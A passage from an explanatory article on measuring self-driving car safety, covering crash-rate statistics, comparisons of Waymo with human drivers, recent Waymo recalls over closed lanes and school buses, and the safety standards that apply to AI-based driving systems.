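| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
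| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal crash | about 0.01 | 300 million |

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

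A car safer than human drivers can easily fail the 300-million-mile test. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Liu and Feng note that some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times as safe as people. At 100 times, or one fatal crash per 10 billion miles, the test would require 30 billion miles without a fatal crash.

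The distances no longer look impossible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result for them. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the distance needed to about 470 million miles.

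### What the robotaxi records show

Driverless cars have now driven enough to be compared with human drivers on less extreme outcomes. The two main recent comparisons are Waymo's own and *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
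| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 222 billion miles in the same locations |
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

Waymo's method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers that covered 56.7 million miles. The company also publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

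The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could hardly explain so large a gap, even with so few crashes. Results for individual cities are less certain. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. The true rate could be as high as 0.045 per million miles by the $3/n$ rule, so the true reduction could be as low as 70%. Atlanta also shows a 100% reduction, but over only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

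The comparison also depends on how unreported human crashes are handled. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. IIHS instead reviewed 736 crashes reported by several self-driving companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. This method is subjective, but it avoids comparing self-driving cars' scraped bumpers with human drivers' crashes that the police recorded.

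Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 3.2 trillion miles, or one per 870,000 km. But those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in one every 490,000 km. A fleet should be compared with the second figure, because its record includes every crash that one of its cars is in. The earlier comparisons used 800,000 km, which counts crashes and so makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. The research policies would still be far behind human drivers after the correction.

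Vehicle age explains little of the difference in injury claims between robotaxis and human-driven cars, even though robotaxis are newer and better maintained than the average car. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared 25 million driverless miles with insurance claims for recent models and for all cars. Injury claims for the driverless cars were 90% lower than for the recent models and 92% lower than for all cars.

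The gains are uneven. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. The published totals don't separate crashes in which the robotaxi hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the robotaxi. The Aachen experiment could not test whether hesitant driving provokes rear-end crashes. If it does, Waymo's totals offer some reassurance that there are not enough of these crashes to cancel the benefit.

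IIHS found much larger differences between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Waymo's analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and they calculate the human baseline differently, so neither refutes the other. The percentage depends on those choices, but both overall results favor Waymo by a wide margin.

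No such comparison exists for the other American robotaxi companies. They have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Without the other companies' mileage, nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical result. The comparison pools every software release since the service began, but a new release may contain a new policy, and the old policy's safety record is only indirect evidence about the new one. If a release drives 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash, its true rate could still be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21.

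### Failures in unusual scenes

Both of those gaps mattered in June 2026, when Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall here means a software update or a restriction on where they drive. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

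Waymo said the cause was its software prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the construction zone "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. It updated the software between June 16 and June 29 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, and in late November it was still working on a fix.

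American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' school-bus failures to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, 2025.

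A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police don't catch every violation.

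Other recent failures involved situations that are rare in ordinary driving. NHTSA describes a 2026 recall of cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Another recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

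A fleet can have these failures and still have a low crash rate. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, although it may have passed close to workers. Waymo's published comparison would have excluded a freeway collision anyway. The failures also came in clusters, with five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so when one misreads a scene, others that reach the same place are likely to do so too. Human errors are much less correlated. For the $3/n$ rule, a million miles driven by a fleet through the same streets are therefore weaker evidence than a million independent miles.

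Miles are also the wrong unit for judging the fixes. Suppose a car enters one of every 1,000 closed lanes it encounters. To show that an update has lowered that rate, the fleet would have to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without an error, however many ordinary miles it drives. The two recall reports list failures but not how many closures or school buses the cars handled correctly, so readers can't calculate the failure rate before or after the update.

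### Which component decided?

Waymo trains its driving software with reinforcement learning in simulation, but the published evidence doesn't support crediting that training for the low crash rates or blaming it for the school bus incidents.

In the school-bus recall, new predictions triggered an existing feature for giving way to priority vehicles. Waymo does not say whether that feature was hand-written or learned. In the construction zones, "and/or" leaves open whether the perception system failed to detect the closure or the planner gave a detected closure too little weight. Either a badly balanced reward or a badly chosen rule could cause the second error. If Waymo's separate validation layer was working as described, it must also have approved those trajectories.

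One of the later school-bus violations involved a human decision. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Retraining the driving policy would not correct the assistant's answer, though a better-designed system might not have acted on it.

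A collision can be just as hard to attribute. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor. If the car could have seen the child in time, perception or braking may have been at fault. If not, the important decision came earlier, when the software set the car's speed on a street full of children and parked cars. That speed could have come from a learned policy, a speed rule or a map.

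The same ambiguity affects the averages. Suppose one policy proposes a dangerous action every 10,000 miles, and its safety filter blocks 99% of such actions. Another proposes one every 100,000 miles, but its filter blocks only 90%. Both cars carry out one dangerous action per million miles, although without their filters the second policy would be ten times as safe as the first.

To separate these effects, a developer would need to log each proposed trajectory, the scene as the system perceived it, and any change that a filter or remote assistant made. It would also need to test the system on the same scenes with and without reinforcement learning. Waymo has published neither such logs nor such a comparison, so its record is good evidence about the complete service but very weak evidence about any one training method.

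### What safety standards ask for

Three documents describe how a developer should argue that an automated car is safe enough, but none sets a universal maximum crash rate.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misreads a closed lane. The standard distinguishes dangerous scenarios the developer knows about from those it has not yet discovered. The developer reduces the known dangers through design and testing, and searches for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

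Nobody can count hazards that have never appeared, but the Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often new ones will. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose testers drive a million kilometres and record 400 types of unusual scene, 50 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next kilometre brings a new type is

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

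or one in 20,000. If many types have appeared only once, the search is far from finished. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the test driving, and it can't say how dangerous the new scenes will be. It also misses any scene whose strangeness nobody noticed.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim about the car. The standard lists the topics the argument must cover but lets the developer choose the tests. The developer must also monitor the cars in use for signs that a claim is false. If the argument depends on cars staying out of closed lanes, every incursion counts against it, even when nobody is hurt, whereas a crash rate leaves out incursions that don't end in a crash. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether it is ready to deploy, and later checks that judgement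 against its crash statistics.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Developers who follow it must justify their training and test data, look for weaknesses in what the system has learned, and explain why the remaining errors are tolerable.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning would need some evidence that a hand-written planner would not. The developer would have to show that the reward ranks dangerous drives below safe ones, and that the simulator's brakes, tyres and road users behave enough like real ones in emergencies. The developer would also need test results for each important kind of scene, including scenes that the training team did not choose, and results from simulations with the safety filter switched off, to show how much the policy relies on it. For unfamiliar scenes, the useful evidence is how often the car detects that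 it can't handle the scene, and whether its fallback then works.

All of that evidence applies to one version of the policy. Guan and Li found that retraining can create more failures than it repairs. A developer that retrains its policy to handle closed lanes therefore has to check that the policy still stops for school buses.
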